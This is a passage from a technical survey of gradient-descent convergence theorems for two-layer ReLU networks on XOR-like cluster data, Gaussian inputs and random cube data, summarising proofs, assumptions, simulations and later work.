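The final theorem, Lemma 5.5, is that the wide network converges in direction to a copy of the same limit if Assumption 5.4 holds and the starting weights are small enough. The proof follows the last phase of the proof for symmetric data, including its use of the local convergence theorem by Lyu and colleagues, but with the four-neuron network in place of the two-neuron one.

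Lyu and colleagues prove which direction their network converges to. They can list the possible KKT directions and rule out the bad ones because the network has only two neurons and the data are linearly separable. Nobody has published such a proof for XOR clusters. Tsoy and Konstantinov knew of general proofs of convergence to zero loss only for networks with a single neuron. They also point out that proving convergence to zero loss would not be enough, because the limit direction would still have to be found.

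Assumption 5.4 at least concerns a single small network, so anyone can test it numerically for a given dataset. If the assumption passes, the result supports a conclusion about every sufficiently wide network on that dataset.

### Do the four neurons fit the data?

The first piece of evidence is Proposition 5.7. It proves that the four-neuron network reaches a point where every margin y_i f(x_i) is above 4.67, provided that:

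- the largest output weight is at most 1,000 times the smallest at the start, in absolute value;
- the largest one starts between 0.001 and 0.5;
- δ + ξ is at most 0.01.

The first two conditions are mild. In a wide network, each of the four neurons stands for about a quarter of the original ones, so the four should be similar in size. For Δ around 0.001, early training should end with weights of order √0.001, or about 0.03. The third condition is stricter, and the eight-point example fails it by a factor of seven. Tsoy and Konstantinov expect the result to hold for wider clusters too.

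The proof shows that a neuron that starts out much smaller than the others catches up. No neuron ever tilts away from its axis by more than an angle with sine δ + ξ, here 0.6°, so each one is almost solely responsible for its own cluster. Once a neuron fits its cluster, the logistic loss there becomes flat and the neuron nearly stops growing, while the smaller neurons continue to grow exponentially. By the time the largest output weight reaches 8/3, the smallest has reached at least 9/4. The margins are then at least

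0.98 × (9/4)² − 0.04 × (8/3)² ≈ 4.68,

where the second term accounts for the interference from other neurons.

This is enough for perfect accuracy but not always for zero loss. Under the late-phase theorem, the loss is certain to tend to zero once its mean drops below (ln 2)/n. With all margins at 4.67, the loss per point is

ln(1 + e^(−4.67)) ≈ 0.0093,

and (ln 2)/n is larger than this only for n up to 74. In the plane, the symmetry conditions force the points into groups of eight, so the largest such dataset has 72 points. For 1,000 points, every margin would have to be about 7.3.

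The limit of 74 comes from the constants in the proposition and is probably not a fundamental limit. With tighter clusters, the same calculation can cover more of the training. If δ + ξ is at most 0.001 and training runs until the largest output weight reaches √12 (about 3.5), the calculation gives margins above 11.8, which is enough for about 90,000 points. But such tight clusters also make the sideways coordinates tiny, which lowers Δ and therefore the size up to which the earlier theorem can follow the wide network.

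### Does the limit have the right direction?

Even when the loss is certain to reach zero, the late-phase theorem guarantees only that the limit is some KKT direction, so we still have to assume that it is the balanced one. Proposition 5.8 makes this assumption plausible by showing that the balanced direction is a strict local maximum of the normalised margin for the four-neuron network. The proof averages the margins over all reflected and swapped copies of a data point. This average, divided by the squared norm of the weights, is at most the normalised margin of the balanced network. It equals this bound whenever every neuron lies on its axis and has |a_j| = ‖w_j‖, even if the four neurons differ in size. But when the sizes differ, the margins in the smallest neuron's cluster are below the average, so the smallest margin reaches the bound only if all four sizes are equal. In the eight-point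 example, the balanced network has a normalised margin of 0.9/8 = 0.1125.

The proposition also describes the wide network's maximum as strict, which seems to be a slip. If several neurons point along e1, we can make one slightly larger and another slightly smaller without changing the function or the total norm, so the maximum is not strict. The final theorem therefore can't determine how the neurons in a group share their total size, but the limiting function is the same for every split.

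A local maximum can attract nearby paths, but this doesn't show that training gets near it, since there could be other KKT directions. Tsoy and Konstantinov consider a direct analysis of the KKT conditions intractable in general, but their bound on the tilt of the neurons may make it feasible here. At small tilts, no neuron switches on or off on any input of its own sign. Each margin is then a concave function of the four vectors |a_j|w_j, so maximising the smallest margin for a given norm becomes a convex problem. Every KKT direction within that range of tilts would therefore have the largest margin available there, and by the proof of Proposition 5.8 only the balanced direction has that margin. If this reasoning is right, the harder part of Assumption 5.4 is to prove that the loss gets below the threshold for wide clusters and large datasets.

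The third piece of evidence is a set of simulations in the plane, with random data that satisfy the four conditions for δ up to 0.01. The four neurons started exactly on the axes, with sizes of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ assigned in three different orders. In all three cases, their sizes became almost identical and their angles to the axes approached zero. The late stages of training are so slow that reaching them required an exponentially increasing step size. Three orderings are a small sample, and because the clusters were very tight, the simulations cannot rule out a different outcome for wider ones.

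### Wide networks at 90° and 60°

In a separate experiment, Tsoy and Konstantinov directly tested the prediction for wide networks. They trained 4,096 ordinary ReLU neurons from small random weights on two datasets of planar clusters, using 8,192 steps of gradient descent. The angle between the cluster directions of the two classes was 90° in one dataset, as in the theory, and 60° in the other.

| Angle between the classes | Scale of the first layer, start to end | Final directions of almost all neurons |
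|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.3 to 5.5 | 0°, 90°, 180°, −90° |
| 60° | 0.3 to 5.9 | −30°, 90°, 150°, −90° |

The few neurons that pointed elsewhere had smaller weights. In both cases the final directions are the extremal directions of G, which suggests that alignment doesn't depend on right angles.

The 60° result also shows that neurons need not point at clusters. Suppose the positive clusters are at 0° and 180° and the negative ones at 60° and 240°. For tight clusters, G is then proportional to |cos θ| − |cos(θ − 60°)|, where θ is the neuron's direction. Its maxima are at −30° and 150°, perpendicular to the negative clusters, and its minima are at ±90°, perpendicular to the positive ones. These are the directions in the experiment. A positive neuron's response to its own cluster is reduced by a factor of cos 30° ≈ 0.87, but it has almost no response to the negative clusters. When the classes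 are 90° apart, each cluster's direction is also perpendicular to the other class, so that case can't show whether neurons point at their own clusters or perpendicular to the other class.

The 60° data violate the reflection condition, because flipping the sign of one coordinate moves the clusters at 60° and 240° to new positions. Lemma 5.5 therefore doesn't cover this dataset, but the general alignment theorem could. Training had practically converged on both datasets by the end. The experiment did not test whether the loss tends to zero or whether the four groups of neurons end up equally large.

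### A test on composite images

If the theory is right, training amplifies the features it finds first until all others are negligible, so a network trained for a long time should become harder to adapt to a new task. Tsoy and Konstantinov tested this with a dataset by Shah and colleagues, in which each image is a handwritten digit from MNIST on top of a photograph from CIFAR-10. The label is the class of the photograph. In the training images, the digit always matches the class (a 1 for every car, for instance), so a network can predict every label from the digit alone. In the test images, the digit is random.

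They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, for 256 passes through the data, starting from weights scaled down by a factor of 32. At regular intervals, they computed its last-layer features for the test images, trained a linear classifier on some of them to recognise the photographs, and measured the classifier's accuracy on the rest.

Accuracy on the photographs peaked at about 45%, compared with around 90% for a network trained on them alone. The same features were enough to read the digits with 99% accuracy, so the network had relied mainly on the digits. Between passes 64 and 256, accuracy on the photographs fell by 8.1 percentage points, with a margin of 0.8.

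Further tests support the idea that the other features shrink without disappearing. Without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the linear classifier kept its accuracy but needed weights about 50 times larger. When the network started from its usual weights, the drop was smaller, 6.4 points with a margin of 2.4. When 5% of the training digits didn't match the photograph, the drop disappeared, although the network still relied mainly on the digits. In that case the network can't fit the training data using the digits alone, so other features still help.

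This experiment provides evidence about which features a network learns, but it has little bearing on the convergence theorem. ResNet-18 is very different from a two-layer network, the images are not XOR clusters, and the training used momentum and weight decay. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, could by itself weaken features the network no longer needs, and the experiment did not separate this effect from the one in the theory.

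### Classes in orthogonal subspaces

An earlier theorem on non-separable data, from *Global Convergence and Geometric Characterization of Slow to Fast Weight Evolution* (Long, Yin and Xin, 2020), does not need the symmetry conditions but requires the two classes to lie in exactly perpendicular subspaces. The inputs have 2d coordinates, with all positive inputs in one d-dimensional subspace and all negative inputs in the other. For d = 1, the subspaces are two perpendicular lines, as in the textbook XOR problem. The network has k neurons with output weight 1 and k with output weight −1. Only the input weights are trained, using the hinge loss.

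When the positive and negative inputs lie in perpendicular subspaces, training splits into two independent problems, one for each class. Each neuron's input weights are the sum of a part in the positive subspace and a part in the negative one. A positive input has a zero dot product with the negative part, so that part doesn't affect the neuron's response to the input, and training on the input doesn't change it. Likewise, negative inputs train only the negative part.

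Within one class, the loss has almost no bad stationary points. If the gradient is zero, the contributions to each neuron's gradient from inputs with positive loss must cancel. But the inputs that activate a neuron all lie on one side of a plane, so these contributions can cancel only if no input with positive loss activates the neuron. The network therefore outputs zero on every input with positive loss, which makes the loss there exactly 1. Long and colleagues assume that the inputs of each class have a probability density that is positive in every direction of the subspace, at all lengths between two bounds. When d is at least 2, this region is connected. The loss varies continuously across it and is either 0 or 1 at each input, so it must be zero everywhere unless the network outputs zero on the entire class.

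For d = 1, the region consists of two separate intervals, one on each side of zero, and the argument fails. The network can fit one interval perfectly while the other stays dead. Training failed in the same way on the four XOR points when a group of neurons was empty. A finite dataset has gaps of this kind in any dimension, so the theorem needs infinitely many data points.

Training goes through a slow phase and a fast phase. The fast phase begins when the neurons for a class point in enough directions that every possible input activates at least one of them. For k random directions in d dimensions, the probability that this is already true at the start is

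2^(1−k) [C(k−1, d) + C(k−1, d+1) + … + C(k−1, k−1)],

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. It is exactly ½ for k = 2d and tends to 1 as k grows. For d = 1 it equals 1 − 2^(1−k), the same probability per class as in Brutzkus and Globerson's proof. In simulations with d = 2, the average number of steps to reach a global minimum fell from 579 with 6 neurons to 83 with 24. When all the neurons started on the same side of a line, it fell only from 672 to 417.

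Like Lemma 5.5, this theorem relies on an unproved assumption about training, in this case that the weights stay bounded. Long and colleagues prove that the loss then tends to zero. They found the assumption reasonable in 2,000 simulated runs with 8 neurons. It is also more plausible for the hinge loss than for the logistic loss, because a point stops contributing to the hinge loss's gradient once its margin reaches 1. Their bound on the length of the slow phase grows exponentially with d.

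| | XOR-shaped clusters | Orthogonal subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| Data | finite, symmetric, in four clusters | infinite, with a density in every direction |
| Inputs of opposite classes | only roughly perpendicular | exactly perpendicular |
| Trained weights | both layers | input weights only |
| Loss | logistic | hinge |
| Method | gradient flow from small weights | gradient descent |
| Unproved premise | the four-neuron network has a balanced limit | the weights stay bounded |
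| Conclusion | direction of the limit | loss tends to zero |

No dataset in the plane satisfies both sets of conditions. Perpendicular classes along the axes put every input on an axis, which non-alignment forbids.

### Later work

No later paper seems to have replaced Assumption 5.4 with a proof. Nguyen and colleagues follow a ReLU network to its limit on data that no line can separate, but only for two neurons and three points. Min and colleagues determine the limit for wide networks, but only on orthogonally separable data, where the two classes eventually train separate neurons. In the eight-point example, by contrast, a neuron along e1 is also active on two negative points, so the groups keep influencing each other.

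Other recent papers study stochastic gradient descent on XOR data. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) trains both layers with the logistic loss and starts with |a_j| = ‖w_j‖, as Tsoy and Konstantinov do, but draws new data at every step. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026) also trains a two-layer ReLU network on data whose labels depend only on the first two coordinates. Its inputs can be arbitrarily close to the boundary between the classes (the "zero margin" in the title), which Assumption 5.1 excludes for any fixed dataset.

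## Assumptions about the distribution: Gaussian inputs and randomly drawn XOR data

When training draws new data at every step, a convergence theorem assumes a probability distribution for the inputs and a rule for the labels, because there is no fixed set of points whose arrangement it could restrict. The two most common input distributions are the standard Gaussian, whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the uniform distribution on the corners of a cube.

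A theorem that assumes a distribution usually concerns the population loss, which is the expected loss on a new input, rather than only the loss on a fixed set of training points. It therefore also covers generalisation. However, the assumption is harder to check. We can compute whether a dataset's inputs are orthogonal, but we can't prove from a finite sample that they were drawn from a Gaussian.

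Assuming that the data come from a specific distribution helps a proof in two ways. Theorists can replace sums over data points with expected values, which sometimes have a closed form. Averages over many independent samples are also close to their expected values with high probability, a property called concentration. With enough samples, gradient descent therefore behaves almost as if it followed the expected gradient.

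### Gradients that depend only on norms and angles

Suppose a ReLU neuron with weights w learns to imitate another with fixed weights v, and both have output weight 1. If the inputs are standard Gaussian and E denotes the expected value, the population square loss is

½E(φ(w·x) − φ(v·x))² = ¼‖w‖² + ¼‖v‖² − g(w, v),

where g(w, v) = E[φ(w·x)φ(v·x)]. The numbers w·x and v·x are jointly Gaussian, and their distribution depends only on ‖w‖, ‖v‖ and the angle θ between the two vectors. The same must be true of g. Cho and Saul worked out the formula in 2009:

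g(w, v) = (1/2π) ‖w‖‖v‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

The gradient of g with respect to w is

(1/2π) (‖v‖ sin θ · w/‖w‖ + (π − θ) v).

When w and v are perpendicular and have length 1, the gradient of the loss is about 0.34w − 0.25v. A gradient step therefore shortens w and adds a multiple of v, which turns the neuron towards its target. The coefficients 0.34 and 0.25 don't depend on the input dimension. On a fixed dataset, the gradient instead depends on which points activate the neuron.

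Brutzkus and Globerson (2017), in *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs*, used this formula to prove one of the first global guarantees for a ReLU network. Their network cuts the input into k non-overlapping pieces, applies the same weight vector w to each piece and averages the k ReLU outputs. A network of the same form with weights w* generates the targets. The population loss then depends only on ‖w‖, ‖w*‖ and the angle between w and w*.

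For k ≥ 2, this loss has three critical points: a local maximum at w = 0, the global minimum at w*, and a saddle at a negative multiple of w* (about −0.24w* for k = 2). Each gradient step gives a positive multiple of w plus a non-negative multiple of w*, so the angle between w and w* never grows. Training can reach the saddle only if it starts exactly opposite w*. With high probability, training from a random start reduces the population loss to order ε within order 1/ε² steps. Without an assumption about the inputs, the same training problem is NP-complete.

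The result is sensitive to the architecture. If neighbouring pieces overlap, the loss also depends on the angles between shifted copies of the weight vector. Brutzkus and Globerson give an example with two weights in which gradient descent gets stuck with probability at least ¼, even with Gaussian inputs. In experiments with more than 1,200 targets, gradient descent from a random start reached the global minimum with an estimated probability of at least 1/17. At that rate, 76 independent restarts would reduce the probability of failure to 1%.

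### Spurious minima despite Gaussian inputs

Gaussian inputs do not always remove the bad minima of ordinary two-layer networks, even when the target neurons are orthogonal. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) shows this for a target that is a sum of k ReLU neurons with orthogonal unit weight vectors. The trained network has the same form, with all output weights fixed at 1, and is trained to minimise the population square loss. This loss has spurious local minima for every k from 6 to 20.

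The proof is computer-assisted because nobody knows a formula for these minima. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent until it stalled at a positive loss, then verified, with guaranteed numerical precision, that the gradient there was tiny and that the loss curved upwards in every direction. A Taylor expansion shows that a true local minimum must lie very close to such a point.

They also measured how often gradient descent ends in such a minimum, using 1,000 random starts for each combination of sizes:

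| Target neurons k | Trained neurons: k | k + 1 | k + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found | none found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | none found |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none found |

In the minimum they found for k = 6, five neurons nearly match five of the targets, and each leans slightly towards the sixth, so that together they reproduce most of its contribution. The remaining neuron points about 140° away from the sixth target, and any path that turns it towards that target must first raise the loss. The mean squared error is only about 2.5% of the target function's variance, so the network is stuck at a fairly good approximation.

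The minima persist in higher input dimensions. When the dimension is high enough, they also exist for nearly all random targets, because random vectors are then almost orthogonal. A guarantee that assumes Gaussian inputs therefore also needs some condition on the width. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) studies symmetric minima of this kind analytically and finds that adding two neurons turns them into saddles. This does not prove that gradient descent succeeds with two extra neurons, since other minima might exist for larger k.

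### What a wide network learns that a kernel method does not

Li, Ma and Zhang (2020), in *Learning Over-Parametrized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks beyond NTK*, prove a positive result for a much wider network. Their target is

f*(x) = a_1|v_1·x| + … + a_d|v_d·x|,

where the directions v_i are perpendicular and the coefficients a_i are positive, of order 1/d, and add up to 1. Since |z| = φ(z) + φ(−z), this is a ReLU network with 2d neurons. The trained network has polynomially many neurons, and the output weight of each equals the norm of its input weights.

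For Gaussian inputs, the population loss splits into a series of terms, each comparing a different moment of the trained neurons with that of the target. The second-order term compares the average of w_j w_jᵀ with the sum of a_i v_i v_iᵀ over the target's directions v_i. If all the coefficients a_i equal 1/d, this sum is the identity matrix divided by d, whichever perpendicular directions the target uses. Random starting weights already match it on average, so this term can't help the network find the directions. The fourth-order and higher terms can, but their gradients are small at first, so training plateaus for a long time before speeding up.

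Kernel methods, which fit a linear combination of fixed features, cannot use the higher terms efficiently. With polynomially many samples, their loss stays at least of order 1/d for some targets of this form. When the coefficients are equal, the target's variance is about 0.36/d, so a kernel method leaves a constant fraction of it unexplained. Li and colleagues prove that their network reaches a loss of order 1/d^(1+Q) for a small positive constant Q.

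The proven advantage is mainly asymptotic. Q is below 1/100, so even in a million dimensions the factor d^Q is at most 1.15. The algorithm is also slightly non-standard, because it stops updating a neuron whose weights exceed a certain size.

### How many samples gradient descent needs

A guarantee for the population loss also needs a bound on the number of samples. For a linear target with Gaussian inputs, *When Both Layers Learn* proves that a number of samples proportional to d suffices to train both layers of a two-neuron network, which is the best possible order. At the bad stationary points of this problem, the two neurons point in the same direction, so the network fits the inputs on one side of a plane and outputs zero on the other. After an early alignment phase, the neurons grow and then converge, with the error shrinking by a fixed factor per step.

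Reusing the same samples at every step makes the proof harder because, after one step, the weights depend on the data and the samples no longer behave like independent draws. *When Both Layers Learn* handles this by proving concentration bounds that hold for all the weights training could visit and tighten near the solution. The theorem also assumes that the two output weights start with opposite signs. In experiments without this condition, training got stuck only when the signs were equal, which happens half the time.

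If the label is the same for x and −x, the neurons get a much weaker training signal. In phase retrieval, for example, the target is (v·x)² and the network has to find the direction v. The average of y x is zero, so it contains no information about v. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, study such targets when n and d grow in a fixed ratio. They prove that gradient descent learns nothing about a direction of this kind in any fixed number of steps.

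After these first steps the gradient is small, so further progress depends on the curvature of the loss. If the number of samples per dimension, n/d, is above a certain threshold, the loss curves downwards in a direction correlated with v, and training can escape along it. For a single GELU neuron on phase retrieval, Montanari and Wang predict a threshold of about 6.0, which matches their simulations. The best known efficient algorithm needs only 0.5. Starting from a good spectral estimate of v instead of random weights closes most of this gap.

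The curvature analysis is rigorous for any fixed number of steps. But escaping takes a number of steps that grows like ln d, and only a heuristic argument and simulations support the claim that the same threshold applies to this longer phase.

### XOR hidden in a high-dimensional cube

XOR has the same symmetry as phase retrieval, because opposite points share a label. In the standard random version, each input is a uniformly random corner of the d-dimensional cube, so every coordinate is 1 or −1, each with probability ½. The label is −x_1x_2, and the other d − 2 coordinates are noise. The first two coordinates form the four XOR points from the earlier section, with a change of labels, but the network has to learn which coordinates matter. The noise has length √(d − 2), whereas the part that determines the label has length √2.

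Kernel methods need about d² samples for this problem. A kernel that treats all coordinates alike cannot single out the relevant product of two coordinates from the d(d − 1)/2 possible ones, about half a million for d = 1,000. In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) prove a lower bound of order d² for the neural tangent kernel on a closely related distribution, in which the relevant coordinates are (±1, 0) or (0, ±1). They also show that order d samples are enough for the network that minimises the logistic loss plus a small penalty on large weights. (One sentence of their theorem gives d² for the network too, apparently by mistake, since the error bound of order √(d/n) for n samples implies d.) However, their proof that training finds this minimum covers only infinitely wide networks trained with a noisy form of gradient descent.

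Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proves that ordinary training needs nearly the same number of samples. Stochastic gradient descent trains both layers of a ReLU network with the logistic loss, using a fresh batch of samples at every step. The output weights start with |a_j| = ‖w_j‖ and random signs, and the width can be anything from a power of ln d to a power of d. With about d samples, up to a factor of a power of ln d, the population loss tends to zero as d grows.

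In the first phase of the proof, gradient descent finds the relevant coordinates. For a neuron with a positive output weight, the useful direction is (1, −1) in the first two coordinates, because the inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have label +1. For a neuron with a negative output weight, it is (1, 1). Let s be the component of a neuron's weight vector along its useful direction. At random initialization, s is only about 1/√d of the vector's length.

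To see how s grows, write each input as z + ξ, where z contains the first two coordinates and ξ the noise. The inputs z + ξ and −z + ξ have the same label and are equally likely. If a neuron is active on both, their pushes on its first two coordinates cancel. If it is inactive on both, there are no pushes. A net push remains only if |w·z| is larger than |w·ξ|, so that the neuron is active on exactly one of them. The probability of this is roughly proportional to |w·z|, and the average push is therefore proportional to the component that is already there:

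ds/dt ≈ 0.4s.

The constant is 1/√(2π) when the logistic loss is multiplied by 2, as in Glasgow's paper. The component along the other diagonal shrinks at the same rate, while the noise components hardly change. The growing component takes about 1.25 ln d units of time to go from a share of 1/√d to a constant share, which is 8.7 for d = 1,000 and 17.3 for d = 1,000,000.

The number of samples needed follows from the same calculation. At the start, the push along the useful direction is of order 1/√d relative to the size of the weights. A batch of B samples estimates this push with a random error of order 1/√B, so B has to exceed d for the push to be larger than the error. The number of steps only has to grow as a power of ln d, so the total number of samples stays close to d.

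Glasgow proves this growth only for neurons that started with a relatively large s. Once the outputs are no longer negligible, the neurons disturb each other, and the proof does not control this disturbance for the rest. The result is still enough, because at the end of the first phase each of the four clusters gets a strong response from at least a tenth of all neurons.

In the second phase, training tunes these features. The network's output now depends almost entirely on the first two coordinates of the input. A neuron aligned with one cluster is active on nearly all of that cluster's points and almost none of the opposite cluster's. As in the four-neuron network of the previous section, the neurons aligned with the cluster that has the smallest margin grow fastest, so the four margins even out.

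Training both layers matters in this phase because a neuron's growth rate depends on its output weight, which grows with the neuron. Neurons with useful features therefore grow exponentially, and the others never gain a significant share of the output. With fixed output weights, growth would be linear, and the proof could not rule out that neurons dominated by noise catch up.

Training from these starting weights is rotation-invariant, which means that rotating all the inputs doesn't change the predictions. No rotation-invariant algorithm can succeed with far fewer samples. Such an algorithm must treat two new inputs alike if they have the same dot products with every training input. With few training inputs, most groups of inputs that it can't tell apart contain many points of both labels. Glasgow shows that with at most d/ln²d samples, the error rate is at least 3%.

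### Noisy XOR clusters

In the next two theorems, the training set is finite, drawn once, and may include some wrong labels. The inputs form four clusters centred at ±μ_1 and ±μ_2, where μ_1 and μ_2 are perpendicular and equally long. The correct label is +1 for the clusters at ±μ_1 and −1 for those at ±μ_2. Only the input weights are trained, on the logistic loss. The theorems reach opposite conclusions about whether the network fits the wrong labels, because they assume different amounts of noise in the inputs.

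In *Random Feature Amplification*, Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022) assume tight clusters, in which a point's typical distance from its cluster's centre is a small fraction of the centre's distance from the origin. One large gradient step turns most neurons from nearly random directions towards one of the centres. After a fixed number of further steps, the network predicts the true label of every training point, including the wrongly labelled ones. If training stops then, the error rate on new data exceeds the rate of wrong labels by at most order 1/√n. This bound doesn't depend on d, unlike the bound of order √(d/n) for the cube, because the signal is much stronger here.

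*Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) assumes Gaussian clusters so wide that an input's noise vector is more than n times as long as its cluster's centre vector, where n is the number of training examples. After one gradient step, the network fits every training label, including the wrong ones, but its error rate on new data is close to 50%.

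At that point, the network is roughly a positive multiple of the linear function

(y_1x_1 + … + y_nx_n)·x.

At a training input x_k, the term y_k‖x_k‖² is larger than the others combined, because inputs in such a high dimension are almost perpendicular. The output therefore has the same sign as the training label, whatever that label is. A new input has no such term. A linear function takes opposite values at μ_1 and −μ_1, which share a label, so it classifies one of these two clusters correctly and the other incorrectly.

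After more training steps, the neurons align with the four centres. The network still fits every training label, but its error rate on new, correctly labelled data drops almost to zero. This delay between fitting and generalising is called grokking. Montanari and Wang also saw grokking in phase retrieval, in a run with 5,000 dimensions and 17.5 samples per dimension.

The theorem of Xu and colleagues holds for at most √n steps, so it doesn't cover the limit of long training. Two of its conditions together also require the dimension d to exceed n⁵, which is 10¹⁵ for n = 1,000 training points. The training inputs are then nearly orthogonal, so they are linearly separable whatever their labels, even though the distribution is not. Fitting the training set is therefore easy, and the XOR pattern makes only generalisation difficult.

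### How often small networks fail

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-Dimensional Limit Theorems for SGD*, calculate how likely a narrow network is to fail on XOR-shaped Gaussian clusters. They train both layers on the logistic loss with a small penalty on large weights, using one new sample per step. As the dimension grows, training reduces to a small set of summary numbers, such as the output weights and the neurons' dot products with the cluster centres. A four-neuron network has 22 of them, and in the limit they follow a system of differential equations.

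If the noise in each coordinate then tends to zero, a network of four neurons goes directly to an optimal classifier with probability 3/32, or about 9%. Four is the smallest number of neurons that can represent the solution without biases. In the other 29/32 of cases, the network first settles at a much worse classifier, an unstable stationary point that takes far longer to leave than to reach. In 500 simulated runs in 500 dimensions, the fractions of success and failure were close to the prediction.

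Here too, gradient descent succeeds only if each of the four clusters has at least one suitable neuron at the start. For m neurons, the formula of Ben Arous and colleagues gives the same probability of this as the formula for fixed datasets in the previous section, so drawing the data at random doesn't remove the need for extra width.

| | Typical noise length ÷ centre length | Trained weights | Outcome |
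|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow | √(d/2) | both layers | low error on new data from about d samples |
| Frei and colleagues | below 1 | input weights | low error, wrong training labels not fitted |
| Xu and colleagues | above n | input weights | fits all labels first, generalises later |
| Ben Arous and colleagues | grows like √d, but the noise per coordinate then tends to 0 | both layers | 9% success with 4 neurons, near 100% with many |

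### Inputs that are neither Gaussian nor uniform

Real inputs fit none of these distributions. Neighbouring pixels of a photograph are strongly correlated, for instance, and nobody knows a formula for the distribution of photographs. The theorems are useful for real data only to the extent that their conclusions still hold when the distribution changes.

Guarantees proved for Gaussian inputs do not hold for every input distribution. Brutzkus and Globerson compared two training sets of 800 points with the same target weights, one with Gaussian inputs and one whose inputs encode a logic puzzle. They trained on both with AdaGrad, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. Training recovered the target weights on the Gaussian data but got stuck on the puzzle data at a loss of 0.06, not far below the loss of about 0.1 for a network with all weights zero. The comparison isolates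 the effect of the inputs, but it doesn't show how training would go on natural data, because the puzzle set was built to be hard.

The result of Frei and colleagues also covers some non-Gaussian data. It requires only that each cluster have a log-concave density (one whose logarithm is a concave function) and equal variance in every direction. Gaussians and uniform distributions on a cube or a ball meet these conditions, but a cluster made up of several separate groups does not. The proof of Xu and colleagues uses the Gaussian assumption largely to establish a few properties of the training set, such as nearly equal lengths and small dot products, which other distributions could also have.

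According to Brutzkus and Globerson, Shamir showed in 2016 that no assumption about the input distribution is enough by itself to make gradient descent efficient when the target network is sufficiently large. This is why the positive results above also restrict the target to a linear function, a sum of perpendicular neurons or an XOR of two coordinates.

Even extending Glasgow's theorem from the cube to Gaussian inputs is an open problem. In the first phase, a neuron's dot product with the noise is approximately Gaussian under both distributions because it sums many small independent terms, so Glasgow expects this part of the proof to carry over. In the second phase, the response depends mainly on two coordinates, which take only four combinations of values on the cube but a continuous range under a Gaussian. If the margins of the four clusters became very unequal, the useful components could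 grow in the wrong direction, and no known argument rules this out.
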